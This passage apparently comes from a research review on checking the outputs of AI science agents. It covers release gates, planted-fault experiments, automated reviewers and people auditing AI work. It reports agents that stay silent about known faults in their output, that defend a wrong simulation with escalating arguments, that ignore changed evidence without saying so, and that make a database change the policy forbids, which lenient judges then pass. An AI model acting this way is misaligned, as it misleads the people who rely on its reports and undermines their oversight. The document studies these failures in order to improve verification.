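The researchers removed parts one after another to find out where the improvement came from. Each row below also lacks the parts removed in the rows above it.

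| Version | Physical laws correct | Enzyme reaction laws correct | Error in predicted particle motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 60.9% | 79.0% | 1.42 |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% | 1.39 |
| Also without the final review | 54.6% | 64.2% | 4.32 |
| Also without the choice among candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% | 25.46 |

Belief updates helped most with the enzyme reactions, where they accounted for nine more correct answers out of 81. They made little difference to the particle predictions, which depended far more on the final review and the choice among candidates. These differences are only a rough guide, because the credit each part gets depends on the order in which the parts are removed. EpiCompass's advantage over a free loop can also be small with a stronger model. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, EpiCompass got 90.1% of the enzyme tasks right and the free loop got 87.7%,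 a difference of two tasks.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, go further in using rival hypotheses to choose experiments. Their agent keeps several structural causal models, which are sets of equations stating how each quantity depends on its causes. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent looks for an experiment on which the models' predictions differ most.
2. It records every model's prediction before running the experiment.
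3. It compares the predictions with the result and describes what each model got wrong.
4. It revises the models, preferring small changes, and discards any revision that conflicts with earlier results.

In the inhibitor example, one model might be that the compound slows the protein, and another that the compound absorbs the light the instrument uses to measure activity. Both predict lower readings, so repeating the same assay at more concentrations might not separate them, but measuring the activity without light would.

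One simulated world had a force that weakened with distance in an unfamiliar way. By round 9, the agent's model had the force halving each time the distance doubled. This model predicted too strong a force at medium range, and by round 30 the agent had added a term that weakened it there. Errors remained at short range, but by round 59 another revision had corrected them and recovered the hidden law.

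On such worlds, GPT-5.5 with EvoSCM scored 75.1% for its explanations, compared with 51.6% for the ordinary agent. In a test on gene networks, where the agent has to work out which genes regulate which, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the whole network in 77.0% of cases with EvoSCM and 18.5% without it. The tests with parts removed help to explain the improvement in the physics worlds:

| Version | Explanation score | Prediction error |
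|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 51.6% | 0.0283 |
| Full EvoSCM, six models | 75.1% | 0.0003 |
| One model at a time | 63.3% | 0.0068 |
| Free rewriting instead of structured revision | 70.7% | 0.0005 |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48.2% | 0.0782 |
| Random experiments | 47.5% | 0.1050 |

Keeping rival hypotheses helped, but the system did slightly worse than the ordinary agent when its hypotheses were written in ordinary text. This is a reason to be cautious about registries of written hypotheses, including the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, although the systems are too different to compare directly. The explicit models also helped little when the agent chose experiments at random.

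The results support tracking beliefs when the hypotheses make precise predictions and the agent uses the differences between those predictions to decide what to do next. However, the results come from simulations in which experiments are easy to run and the right answer is known. A chemist may have only enough compound for a few assays and may lack equations for some sources of error.

### Withdrawing a theory without replacing it

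An agent can also give up a wrong theory and still fail to find a better one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study this in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, using a simulated world where several visible objects can be parts of one hidden individual and take turns acting. They first teach the agent a theory that every visible object acts independently. This theory works perfectly on the first examples, then fails in all five parts of the world, where each failure has a plausible local explanation.

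When agents had to work out for themselves what kinds of things the world contained, eleven models in a basic free loop withdrew the taught assumption in 46.1% of runs on average, but none of the models proposed the hidden individuals or redefined the variables to fit them. More advanced commercial systems did somewhat better, and one redefined the variables in some runs. No system could exactly predict the effects of a new intervention within the normal limit of 200 actions.

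A registry that counted only refuted hypotheses would record many of these runs as successful revisions. In the inhibitor example, the agent might correctly withdraw "the compound inhibits the protein" after a failed assay and never consider that the compound had broken down in storage. Truth maintenance would remove the conclusions that depended on inhibition, but someone would still have to think of the new explanation and test it.

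## Which checks keep wrong results from being released

An agent can withdraw a mistaken conclusion partway through its work without much harm. Once it has sent its report, a chemist may order more of a compound or start the next experiment before any correction arrives. Acharya and colleagues therefore treat releasing a result as a separate decision. They planted faults in two workflows with known correct answers, then switched parts of the surrounding software on and off to see which ones kept wrong results from reaching the user.

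### Finished results and valid results

Each workflow starts with a task contract that nobody can change during the run. It specifies the quantity to calculate, the sources, the units and tolerances, the checks and the cost units each one uses, and the corrections the software may attempt. Some checks are mandatory and others optional. Each step is limited to three attempts and each run to 60 cost units.

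A deliverable is valid if it matches the correct answer within the contract's tolerance. A complete, intact and available file can still fail this test, for example if an epidemic simulation used a numerical setting too loose to calculate the peak accurately. A workflow can err by releasing an invalid result or by withholding a valid one.

Runs often finish but give wrong results, even when nobody has planted a fault. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote 220 input files for MOOSE, a program that simulates coupled physical processes. The researchers compared the equations in each file with an expert's version. Of the files that ran to completion, 39% to 56%, depending on the model, described a different problem from the one requested, often because of a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. In a subset that the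 researchers solved, 56 of 63 faulty files gave solutions that differed from the reference by more than 1%, compared with 6 of 48 files that passed every check.

Agents may not report faults in their own results. In the astrophysics workflows that *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) examined, the agent never gave an unprompted warning about known faults in its output. *AutoMOOSE* (2026), a system for simulating how crystal grains grow, uses one component to check whether the run reached its end time and another to test the result against physical laws, for example that the number of grains never increases.

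### Two workflows with planted faults

Acharya and colleagues used two seven-step workflows. In each, a shared first step leads to two branches of three steps, and each branch ends in a deliverable. The first workflow uses a published table of scores for 28 methods of finding genetic variants in sequencing data. One branch compares the average scores for different amounts of padding, the extra DNA bases included around each target region. The other ranks all 28 methods. The second workflow simulates two epidemics with the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Each branch reports figures for one epidemic, including the size and timing of its peak.

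For every policy they tested, the researchers ran five instances of each workflow in each of six situations, for a total of 60 runs and 120 requested deliverables per policy.

| Situation | What happens | Deliverables affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing goes wrong | 0 |
| Benign | The input changes harmlessly, for example in its format or units | 0 |
| Silent error | One deliverable comes out wrong without failing a mandatory check | 10 |
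| Stale input | A step uses an outdated version | 10 |
| Shared ancestor | An error in a shared step or input makes both deliverables wrong without failing a mandatory check | 20 |
| Late notice | During the run or after release, a notice arrives that something earlier was wrong | 15 |

In one late-notice run from the development stage, the working copy of the table had two padding labels swapped for one method. Every mandatory check passed, and the draft report listed 50 bases as the best padding. After an erratum arrived, the software recomputed all seven steps with the correct labels, and the best padding was 100 bases.

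A separate program, the oracle, labelled the results after each run, and the workflow software had no access to it. For the table, the oracle recalculated the answers from its own copy of the data. For the epidemics, it used mathematical formulas instead of repeating the simulation, so it could not make the same solver error. But the oracle and the workflow shared a task description and a transcription of the source, so a mistake in the description or the transcription could have gone unnoticed. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes such a case in a satellite catalogue, where supposedly independent checks shared an error.

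### What each policy released

A policy here is a set of rules for checking, correcting and releasing results. The table's "valid" column excludes any result that the software later retracted, but a wrong result counts as released even if the software later retracted it.

| Policy | What the software does | Valid | Invalid | Optional checks added | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Runs every check and stops the whole run at the first failure | 48 | 0 | All run by default | 13.00 |
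| Contain | Runs every check and blocks only what depends on the failure | 64 | 0 | All run by default | 15.50 |
| Rules | Runs mandatory checks and attempts corrections | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.07 |
| Risk-Local | Estimates risk from a result's own record, then decides whether to check, release or withhold it | 51 | 0 | 235 | 15.80 |
| Risk-Lineage | Does the same, but also uses the records of earlier steps | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.65 |
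| Validate-All | Follows Rules, but adds every available optional check | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.17 |
| Random-Matched | Follows Rules, but adds optional checks at random, about as many as Risk-Lineage | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.76 |

All seven policies started from the same dependency graphs and tracked versions, yet Rules released 37 wrong results. Rules was supposed to add optional checks when a mandatory check found an error of at least half the tolerance, but it never added any. It therefore had the workflow's structure without any further checks on the content.

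With that structure, the software detected the stale inputs and recomputed from current versions, so all ten affected deliverables were valid. But it can miss wrong numbers in a table that is the current version and in the right place in the graph. All 20 shared-ancestor errors got through, along with all 10 silent errors and 7 of the 15 late ones.

Halt and Contain both run every check, so comparing them shows the value of containment. Contain released 16 more valid results because a fault in one branch did not stop the other. Its total of 64 is exactly the number of deliverables that the faults could not reach. It could not recover the rest because it makes no corrections.

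Validate-All combined full checking with corrections and released 48 more valid results than Contain. It also unnecessarily retracted seven valid results after releasing them. In those cases, the software had already corrected a step, but a late notice about that step applied to every version of it, including the corrected one. The software withheld the one remaining deliverable.

The zeros in the table partly reflect the test's design. The researchers created both the faults and the checks, and they included a silent error only if at least one optional check could detect it, so running every check was likely to work well. Even if the results were independent, zero errors among the 119 results that Validate-All released would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2.5%, since 0.975¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.05. The results were not independent, because the 60 instances came from only 16 groups of related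 cases.

The researchers also added Validate-All and Random-Matched after seeing in the first results that Rules never used an optional check. Halt and Contain, which were in the original plan, also ran every check and released no wrong results. The finding that content checks prevented wrong releases is therefore fairly secure for these faults, but tests on two small workflows cannot show how often real errors would escape.

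### The release threshold

The two risk-based policies use a statistical model, fitted to 2,000 decisions from development runs, to estimate the probability *p* that a result is invalid. They then compare the expected losses from releasing and withholding it. A withheld result costs 30 units, which is the run's budget of 60 divided by its two deliverables. A wrong release costs 150 units, and it also leaves the user without a valid result, which adds another 30:

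loss from releasing = (150 + 30) × p = 180p

loss from withholding = 30

Releasing is better when its expected loss, 180p, is less than 30, so the risk p must be below 30/180 = 1/6. At a risk of 0.10, the expected loss is 18, so releasing is better. At 0.25, it is 45, so withholding is better.

The software can also run an optional check first. In development runs, these checks caught 84.2% of invalid results, raised no false alarms and cost 1.98 units on average. If the software withholds results that fail and releases those that pass, then

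loss from checking first = 1.98 + (30 × 0.842p) + (180 × 0.158p) ≈ 1.98 + 53.7p

The middle term covers wrong results that the check catches, and the last covers those it misses.

| Risk | Release | Withhold | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 30 | 2.5 | Release |
| 0.10 | 18 | 30 | 7.4 | Check |
| 0.25 | 45 | 30 | 15.4 | Check |

By this formula, running a check is the best choice when the risk is between about 1.6% and 52%, which helps explain why Risk-Lineage ran so many checks. At higher risks, it is better to withhold the result without checking it. The threshold of 1/6 matters mainly when no suitable check is left.

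If releasing a wrong result is *r* times as bad as withholding a result, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). Raising *r* from 5 to 20 lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 4.8%. In a replay of 477 decisions, this change increased the number of times Risk-Lineage would withhold a result from 59 to 399. People who understand the consequences should therefore choose *r*, since a chemist screening thousands of compounds can tolerate more mistakes than a doctor choosing a dose.

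The estimates of *p* also depend on the planted faults, which affected 55 of the 120 deliverables. A laboratory with fewer or different errors would have to refit the model.

### Checking some results or all of them

Risk-Lineage ran 31% fewer optional checks than Validate-All and cost 22% less, but it delivered 12 fewer valid results. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much time or material a check uses. Skipping a two-second file comparison is hardly worth losing a valid result, but skipping an unnecessary repeat assay could save scarce material.

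It is also unclear whether the risk estimates picked the right results to check. Random-Matched released three wrong results and Risk-Lineage released none, but a difference of three is too small to rule out chance. The two delivered almost the same number of valid results, and Risk-Lineage cost slightly less. Before a check had run, the risk model also predicted poorly which results were invalid. Given one valid and one invalid result, it rated the invalid one riskier only about 65% of the time.

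Lineage helped in only one workflow. In the epidemic workflow, Risk-Local and Risk-Lineage each delivered 49 valid results out of 60. In the table workflow, Risk-Lineage delivered 51 and Risk-Local only 2. Risk-Local even withheld all 20 results from the clean and benign runs. Its estimate stayed above the threshold at steps that had no optional check. Adding the records of earlier steps lowered the estimate enough for the workflow to continue. The large difference may therefore come from this one weakness of Risk-Local.

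Other work suggests that the timing of checks matters. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that coding agents solved 76.6% of tasks when the system checked 4% of their steps, all near the end, and 75.0% when it checked every fifth step, which took about five times as many checks. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a way to find the steps most vulnerable to errors and check those within a fixed budget, but the method needs example runs with known correct answers.

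### Why the language model made no difference

In another part of the experiment, Acharya and colleagues used a language model as both proposer and reviewer. As the proposer, it chose a correction for a faulty step from a fixed list, which included trying again, recomputing and using an approved alternative. As the reviewer, it checked each deliverable, which could be released only with its approval. The software still controlled when to correct, check or withhold a result.

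With Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.2, the releases were the same as without a model. With Gemma 3, Risk-Lineage delivered 84 valid results instead of 100. None of the models reduced the number of wrong releases, and Rules still released 37 wrong results with each.

The reviewer approved all 846 results it saw, including 132 that were invalid. It could hardly have caught the invalid ones, because the software sent it only results with no unresolved problem and its instructions were to approve such results.

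With an earlier version of the instructions, the reviewer in a development test under Rules answered "uncertain" because optional checks had not run. The same weakness later let 37 wrong results through. The menu offered no way to request a check, so the reviewer blocked every release, good or bad. The researchers considered adding that option but did not, because it would have given Rules the same actions as Risk-Lineage. Instead, they told the reviewer that a missing optional check was not enough reason to object.

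The experiment therefore shows that a model adds little when it can neither order a check nor reject a result. It doesn't test a model that can choose its own checks. Such a model might do better, but it can fail badly when asked to judge its own work without new evidence. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), an agent produced a simulation in which a surface coating grew about 200 times too fast. When challenged, it defended the result with increasingly sophisticated but wrong arguments.

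### Other experiments that switch checks on and off

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested checks on agents that analyse data from astronomy, biomedicine and other fields. Their software compares each database query with what the agent has already learned about the data. For example, it rejects a filter for "United States" if the agent has seen a complete list of values containing only "USA" and "Canada". If the agent has seen only a preview, the software allows the query, because "United States" might appear further down.

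With these checks switched off, the number of tasks that ended in a normal-looking wrong answer rose from 289 to 377 out of 1,054. Average scores fell on all three benchmarks, by 2.3 to 10.2 percentage points. The same switch turned off feedback and automatic repairs, so the benefit of the checks alone is unknown. The 289 wrong answers given with the checks on often involved choosing the wrong data, a choice the software mostly leaves to the agent.

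*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) similarly found that checks kept out bad simulations, while corrections made by added code produced good ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote input files for simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. With documentation and examples to consult, it wrote 20 files with a valid structure, but none led to a simulation that passed the acceptance checks. All 20 passed once ordinary code corrected the files and calculated details such as the initial pressure.

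In a separate test, the researchers planted seven defects and switched off the checks that normally run before a simulation. Five defects crashed the simulation or failed a physics check afterwards. The two that passed were a negative density for solid rock and a sealing layer that let fluid through as easily as the storage layer. Neither error noticeably changed anything that the later checks measured.

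Physics checks can also pass a simulation of the wrong experiment. One user asked for carbon dioxide to enter the ground at 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days and then stop. The model wrote files that set the rate at 5 or 10 kilograms per second and never stopped the injection. The mass-balance check still passed because the amount stored matched the amount injected. Catching the mistake required comparing the files with the user's request.

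*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about blocking wrong results. It reports that 11 of 15 public research databases silently mishandled at least one kind of faulty query. Some ignored a misspelled filter and returned a count that was far too large.

The software runs extra queries to detect errors such as a database ignoring a filter. Suppose a database contains 120 human proteins. One query counts those that are kinases and another counts those that are not, so the two counts should add up to 120. If the database ignores the kinase filter, both queries return 120, and the total of 240 reveals the error.

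The researchers tested seven open-weight models on databases with planted faults and varied what happened after a failed check.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0% to 3.7% |

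The check supplied the evidence, but the models used it unreliably. Withholding the number made their judgement matter much less. Blocking without good evidence did not help. When the software enforced the verdict of a model judge that had not seen the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were wrong.

Withholding results mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. With faults present, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, although accuracy on fault-free tasks did not change. In tests on real databases where the documentation gave the wrong name for a filter, the software rejected that name before the query ran, so the agent could try another, and the share of correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

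Dip and colleagues also tried automatic repair, in which the software recounts in a different way. On fault types the researchers had not planned for, the software marked 49 wrong repaired answers as verified. A repaired result therefore needs a check that does not depend on the repair.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that gates had no statistically significant effect on a general agent benchmark. In that test, one verifier received a flawed summary of the evidence.

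### Checks that do not work

These experiments mostly used checks that could detect the faults in question. Checks in everyday use may be much worse. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 checks in a commercial-style setting, an agent that builds interactive content for users. Xu compared how often each check flagged broken and acceptable outputs:

separation = share of broken outputs flagged − share of acceptable outputs flagged

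The best check flagged 63 of 235 broken outputs and 15 of 315 acceptable ones, a difference in flag rates of 0.22. Only one other check clearly distinguished the two groups, and nine showed no detectable difference. Three of those nine never flagged anything, and three others flagged nearly everything. In a separate test, a blank-screen detector missed all 90 blank screens. The "broken" and "acceptable" labels came partly from the system's own model judge, but people labelled the blank screens.

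The software also skipped several checks on about 16% of broken outputs, which it had classified as unsafe to test, and recorded each skipped check as a pass. These checks therefore could not catch more than about 84% of broken outputs. Acharya and colleagues avoid this problem for mandatory checks by blocking any result whose check is missing or fails to run.

A check can also work correctly but compare the result with the wrong specification. Acharya and colleagues wrote the task contracts themselves, but in practice a model may have to work out what the user wants. Song and colleagues tested this situation by having models write a specification from each request. Software then compared the simulation file with that specification and reported any differences to the model.

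For three of the seven models, this report led to worse files than asking the model to check its own work. When GPT-5.4 mini misread a request, for instance, it sometimes changed a correct file to match its mistaken specification. After the researchers corrected the specifications, the report helped all three models more than self-checking did. In the inhibitor example, a contract that mistakenly named the mouse protein could block the correct assay and release a result for the wrong species.

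## Whether anyone acts on visible intermediate steps

Recording a failed control helps only if a person or program acts on it. In tests by Abaskohi and colleagues, giving an agent a graph of its claims and evidence barely reduced its premature commitments until software began to block them. But an automated reviewer or a scientist might also notice the failed control and reject the conclusion, which would make such blocking less important.

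### Agents that notice missing evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often collect a result and never use it. Logs are less helpful when an agent does a sound analysis but then gives an answer it already knew. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran a similar test by editing the data.

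They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built from published studies of gene activity in individual cells. One question asks which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. Here it was how much more active each gene is in endothelial cells than in other cells. They then made three altered versions of the data:

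| Version | Change for the tendon question | Response that follows the data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit | Shuffle the cells and genes, and rename the cells and donors | Still answer PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | Say that the data cannot decide |
| Evidence reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, in every cell | Answer PAX7 |

The researchers recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, so the researchers wrote all versions, including the original, with the same program. Agents worked in a fresh folder without web access and received the same prompt for every version. Harmless edits changed the agents' answers no more often than running the agent again did.

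The main results come from three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), each run three times per version. They answered 95% of questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was missing, only 35% of runs reported that the question could not be answered from the data, and 84% of those runs still gave the original answer. On the tendon question, Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was absent from the gene list, but still chose it as "the only option left".

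When the evidence pointed to a different answer, 61% of runs followed it and 30% kept the original answer. Two GPT-5.6 models followed the reversed evidence in 65% and 63% of runs.

Zhang and Li combine these tests into one measure. A run counts towards evidence-grounded accuracy only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent answers correctly with the original data.
- It changes its answer, or says that the data cannot decide, when the evidence is missing.
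- It gives the new answer when the evidence is reversed.

On the tendon question, all 16 runs across agents were correct at first. Five followed the swap, but only three of those also reacted to the missing gene, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16 (19%). The Claude models averaged 41% across all 18 questions. Even this is generous, because an agent can meet the second condition by reporting the problem and still choosing the original answer.

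Keeping the original answer was sometimes reasonable. The tendon question is about what researchers used, and a biologist might know without seeing any data that PECAM1 is a standard marker. In another case, an agent found that the gene for rhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, appeared most active in cone cells. It decided that the data were mislabelled and answered "rods". A scientist might suspect the same thing. But in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, so a reader would not have learned of it from the explanation.

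To find out whether prior knowledge was getting in the way, the researchers replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks.

| Claude models, ten gene tasks | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |

The agents could analyse the data well enough to get the right answer, but they followed the evidence much more often when they could not recognise the genes. A laboratory could check an agent's analysis by hiding the identities of the genes, as experimenters hide which sample received a treatment.

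The answer format also mattered. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, agents chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence and never with the original data. The option helped less with reversed evidence, where 21% of answers still matched the original answer, compared with 30% without the option. Dip and colleagues found far fewer wrong answers when agents had a similar option, "cannot be determined".

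The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 18 questions. For example, Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence in 59% of runs, with a 95% interval from 39% to 80%.

### Automated reviewers

A separate model can review an agent's steps, but the reviewer's verdict depends heavily on its instructions. Zhang and Li gave a Claude Opus 5.5 judge the question, the benchmark's original answer and a shortened log of each run. They compared the judge's scores for runs that followed the reversed evidence and runs that did not. In a random pair with one run of each kind, the run that followed the evidence had only a 12% chance of scoring higher, counting ties as half.

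The judge had not been told that the data had changed, and its reference answer was the old one, which could have biased it toward the other runs. When the researchers told it that matching the reference was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, the figure rose to 83% on the same log.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im tested automated reviewers on a larger scale, but in customer service rather than science. Agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers and could change a database, subject to a written company policy. Im ran each of 90 tasks three times with each of two agent models at each of four levels of gating, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

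In one episode, an agent cancelled a customer's flight reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the model judge passed it, even though the transcript included the agent's tool calls.

Two people labelled 120 of the episodes, 11 of which contained a forbidden database change. The table shows how several reviewers did when they had the full transcripts. It also shows the results of a simple check that uses no model and compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred.

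| Reviewer | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check | 0 | 2 |

Giving the judges the policy did not help the weaker one, and it made the stronger one reject most of the good work. Repeating the review would not have revealed the problem, because the judge in the main experiment, which used GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes.

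The simple check's perfect score is unsurprising because an episode counted as one of the 11 only if a change occurred in a task that did not call for one, which is what the check detects. The check also needs someone to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change. When a task did call for one, the check could not tell whether the agent had made the right change. It missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people judged the agent's decision wrong. In 25 of those 29, the agent had made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

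Im also tested gates. Before each database change, a verifier model read a summary of the conversation and judged whether the change was justified. At the lowest of three levels, the software recorded any objection but let the change go ahead. At the middle level, the software asked the agent to try again up to twice, then let the last attempt through. Only the highest level could block the change.

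Without gates, 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%) contained a forbidden change. Even the highest level of gating did not reduce this rate by a statistically significant amount, and it may have done harm on retail tasks with GPT-4.1. In 17 pairs of runs on those tasks, only the agent without gates made the right decision about whether to change the database, while in 4 pairs only the agent with gates did. The study made many comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance.

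The summaries are probably part of the problem. They kept only the first 800 characters of each recent message and covered fewer messages when the text was still too long. In one episode, the customer's order was pending and could still be changed, but this information began at character 950. The verifier rejected the valid change five times because the summary didn't show that the order was pending. In another episode, the summary omitted the messages in which the customer had confirmed their identity.

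Im traced only these two gate failures in detail and did not rerun the experiment with better summaries, so how much they explain is unknown. But the same mistake could easily happen in a laboratory. A verifier that receives only the beginning of a long assay log might not see that the control passed, and so block a valid result. A reviewer's input can also favour approval. In the experiment by Acharya and colleagues, the reviewer received only results that its instructions told it to approve.

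### People checking AI work

A scientist may understand the problem better than a model judge, but still needs time and a reason to check the intermediate steps. The closest controlled studies test smaller tasks than checking a whole scientific analysis. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public checked facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

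| Material | Seconds per answer | Correct judgements | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then

wrong answers accepted = (acceptance rate − accuracy + 0.30) / 0.60

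For the group with explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60 ≈ 0.60. Overall accuracy hides the problem because this group also accepted nearly all the correct answers. The groups were about equally confident, but people with explanations had more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts.

The explanations were also more one-sided than participants knew. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes objected to a wrong one. The result is therefore a warning about showing people a persuasive defence of a claim, and a more balanced explanation might do less harm. Experts with a stake in the answer might also be more careful.

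*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA, who were closer to the intended users. Each participant edited two AI-written texts about research papers on Mars missions. For one text, they had ordinary links to source passages. For the other, they had an interface that split the AI's answers into claims, matched these with evidence from the papers, and marked unsupported claims and omissions.

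The detailed view lowered their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they did not edit the text more. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − (word edits / length of the longer text)

so a score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing. Average reliance was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with the detailed view. The participants also found the detailed view harder to use.

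The guideline of about 20 minutes per task may explain part of this. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others complained about slow responses and a cluttered screen. The reliance score also counts edits regardless of their quality, so the study does not establish whether people corrected more errors. It does show that a scientist can become more suspicious of a text and still leave it largely unchanged.

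Long lists of steps cause similar difficulties. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people reviewed the actions of an agent that uses a computer. They missed errors in step lists and felt overwhelmed by long ones, while summaries could hide the errors. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants also found long reasoning traces hard to follow, and one asked for a tool to review each step and flag possible errors.

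*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted several kinds of error in written reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest to detect. People seem to assume that the missing step was too obvious to mention. In the inhibitor case, someone reading a clear account of the literature search and assay design could easily overlook that nobody ran the assay.

*AutoResearch* designs, but does not run, a more direct test of whether records help people audit research. Between 15 and 30 people with research-engineering experience would each inspect the output of four agent runs, with 15 minutes for each run. For two runs, they would have the ordinary folder of files. For the other two, they would also see links from claims to evidence, the current status of each claim, and the software's reasons for allowing or refusing export.

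In every run, one piece of evidence would have become invalid after the agent drafted its paper. The researchers would measure how quickly people found it, how accurately they identified the affected claims and how many outdated statements they missed. Participants would know that each run contained a fault, so they might search harder than a busy scientist would. Because no run would be sound, the study also could not measure how often people reject good work. The developers do not yet claim that their records help reviewers.

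### The limit on expert attention

Even a good reviewer can check only a limited amount of work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate without making them similarly easy to test. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist there, expects scientists to begin the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses that agents ran overnight. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on the company's Co-Scientist agent, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Catching such a claim may take deep expertise.

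Mathematics has an advantage because a computer can check proofs written in a formal language. Even so, Thang Luong, who led work on a proof-writing agent, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. According to the essay, peer review is already under strain as scientists use AI to write more papers and grant applications. These are the views of people who build agents, and the essay does not measure the size of the backlog.

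In most sciences, reading also can't replace an experiment. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz, a Stanford University researcher, picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, while Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Peltz and the agent both had reasons for their choices, but it took laboratory tests to find out which drugs worked.

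Software can free people's time for questions that need judgement. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who had the full article took 46 seconds per answer. At that pace, checking the 639 numbers in ScientistOne's 15 papers would take about eight hours. Software traced all but 12 of those numbers to a log line, and a person could check the other 12 in about nine minutes at the same pace, leaving more time for the papers' conclusions.

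### What an inspection view should show

A scientist deciding whether to trust a result needs the facts that bear on that decision more than a complete history. For the inhibitor, an invented view might look like this:

| Part of the view | What the chemist sees |
|---|---|
| Claim and current verdict | "The compound inhibits the human protein": not established |
| Deciding artifact | The readings from the second assay, with the raw file one click away |
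| Failed checks | The known inhibitor showed only a third of its usual strength |
| Unmet dependencies | No assay with a passed control |
| What would change the verdict | A new run in which the control passes and the compound lowers activity to less than 80% of the untreated level |

The chemist should be able to open the actual readings. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recommends checking raw data and logs because models tend to treat errors as meaningful results and overrate mediocre ones. The study by Irons and colleagues also suggests showing the evidence before any model's argument for the claim. Any summary in the view must include the failed control.

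Software can compare a dependency graph with the completed steps and list unmet dependencies, such as a missing assay. A log contains only what happened, so the reader has to notice that a step is missing. The software cannot identify a missing test if the planner never included it in the graph.

The last row gives the chemist something to do besides accept or reject the claim. *DISCERN* (2026) proposes that people supervise scientific agents by asking which evidence would change a claim, but it does not test whether asking this improves their decisions. The view should also let the chemist record that the evidence is insufficient, since agents used such an option when they had it.

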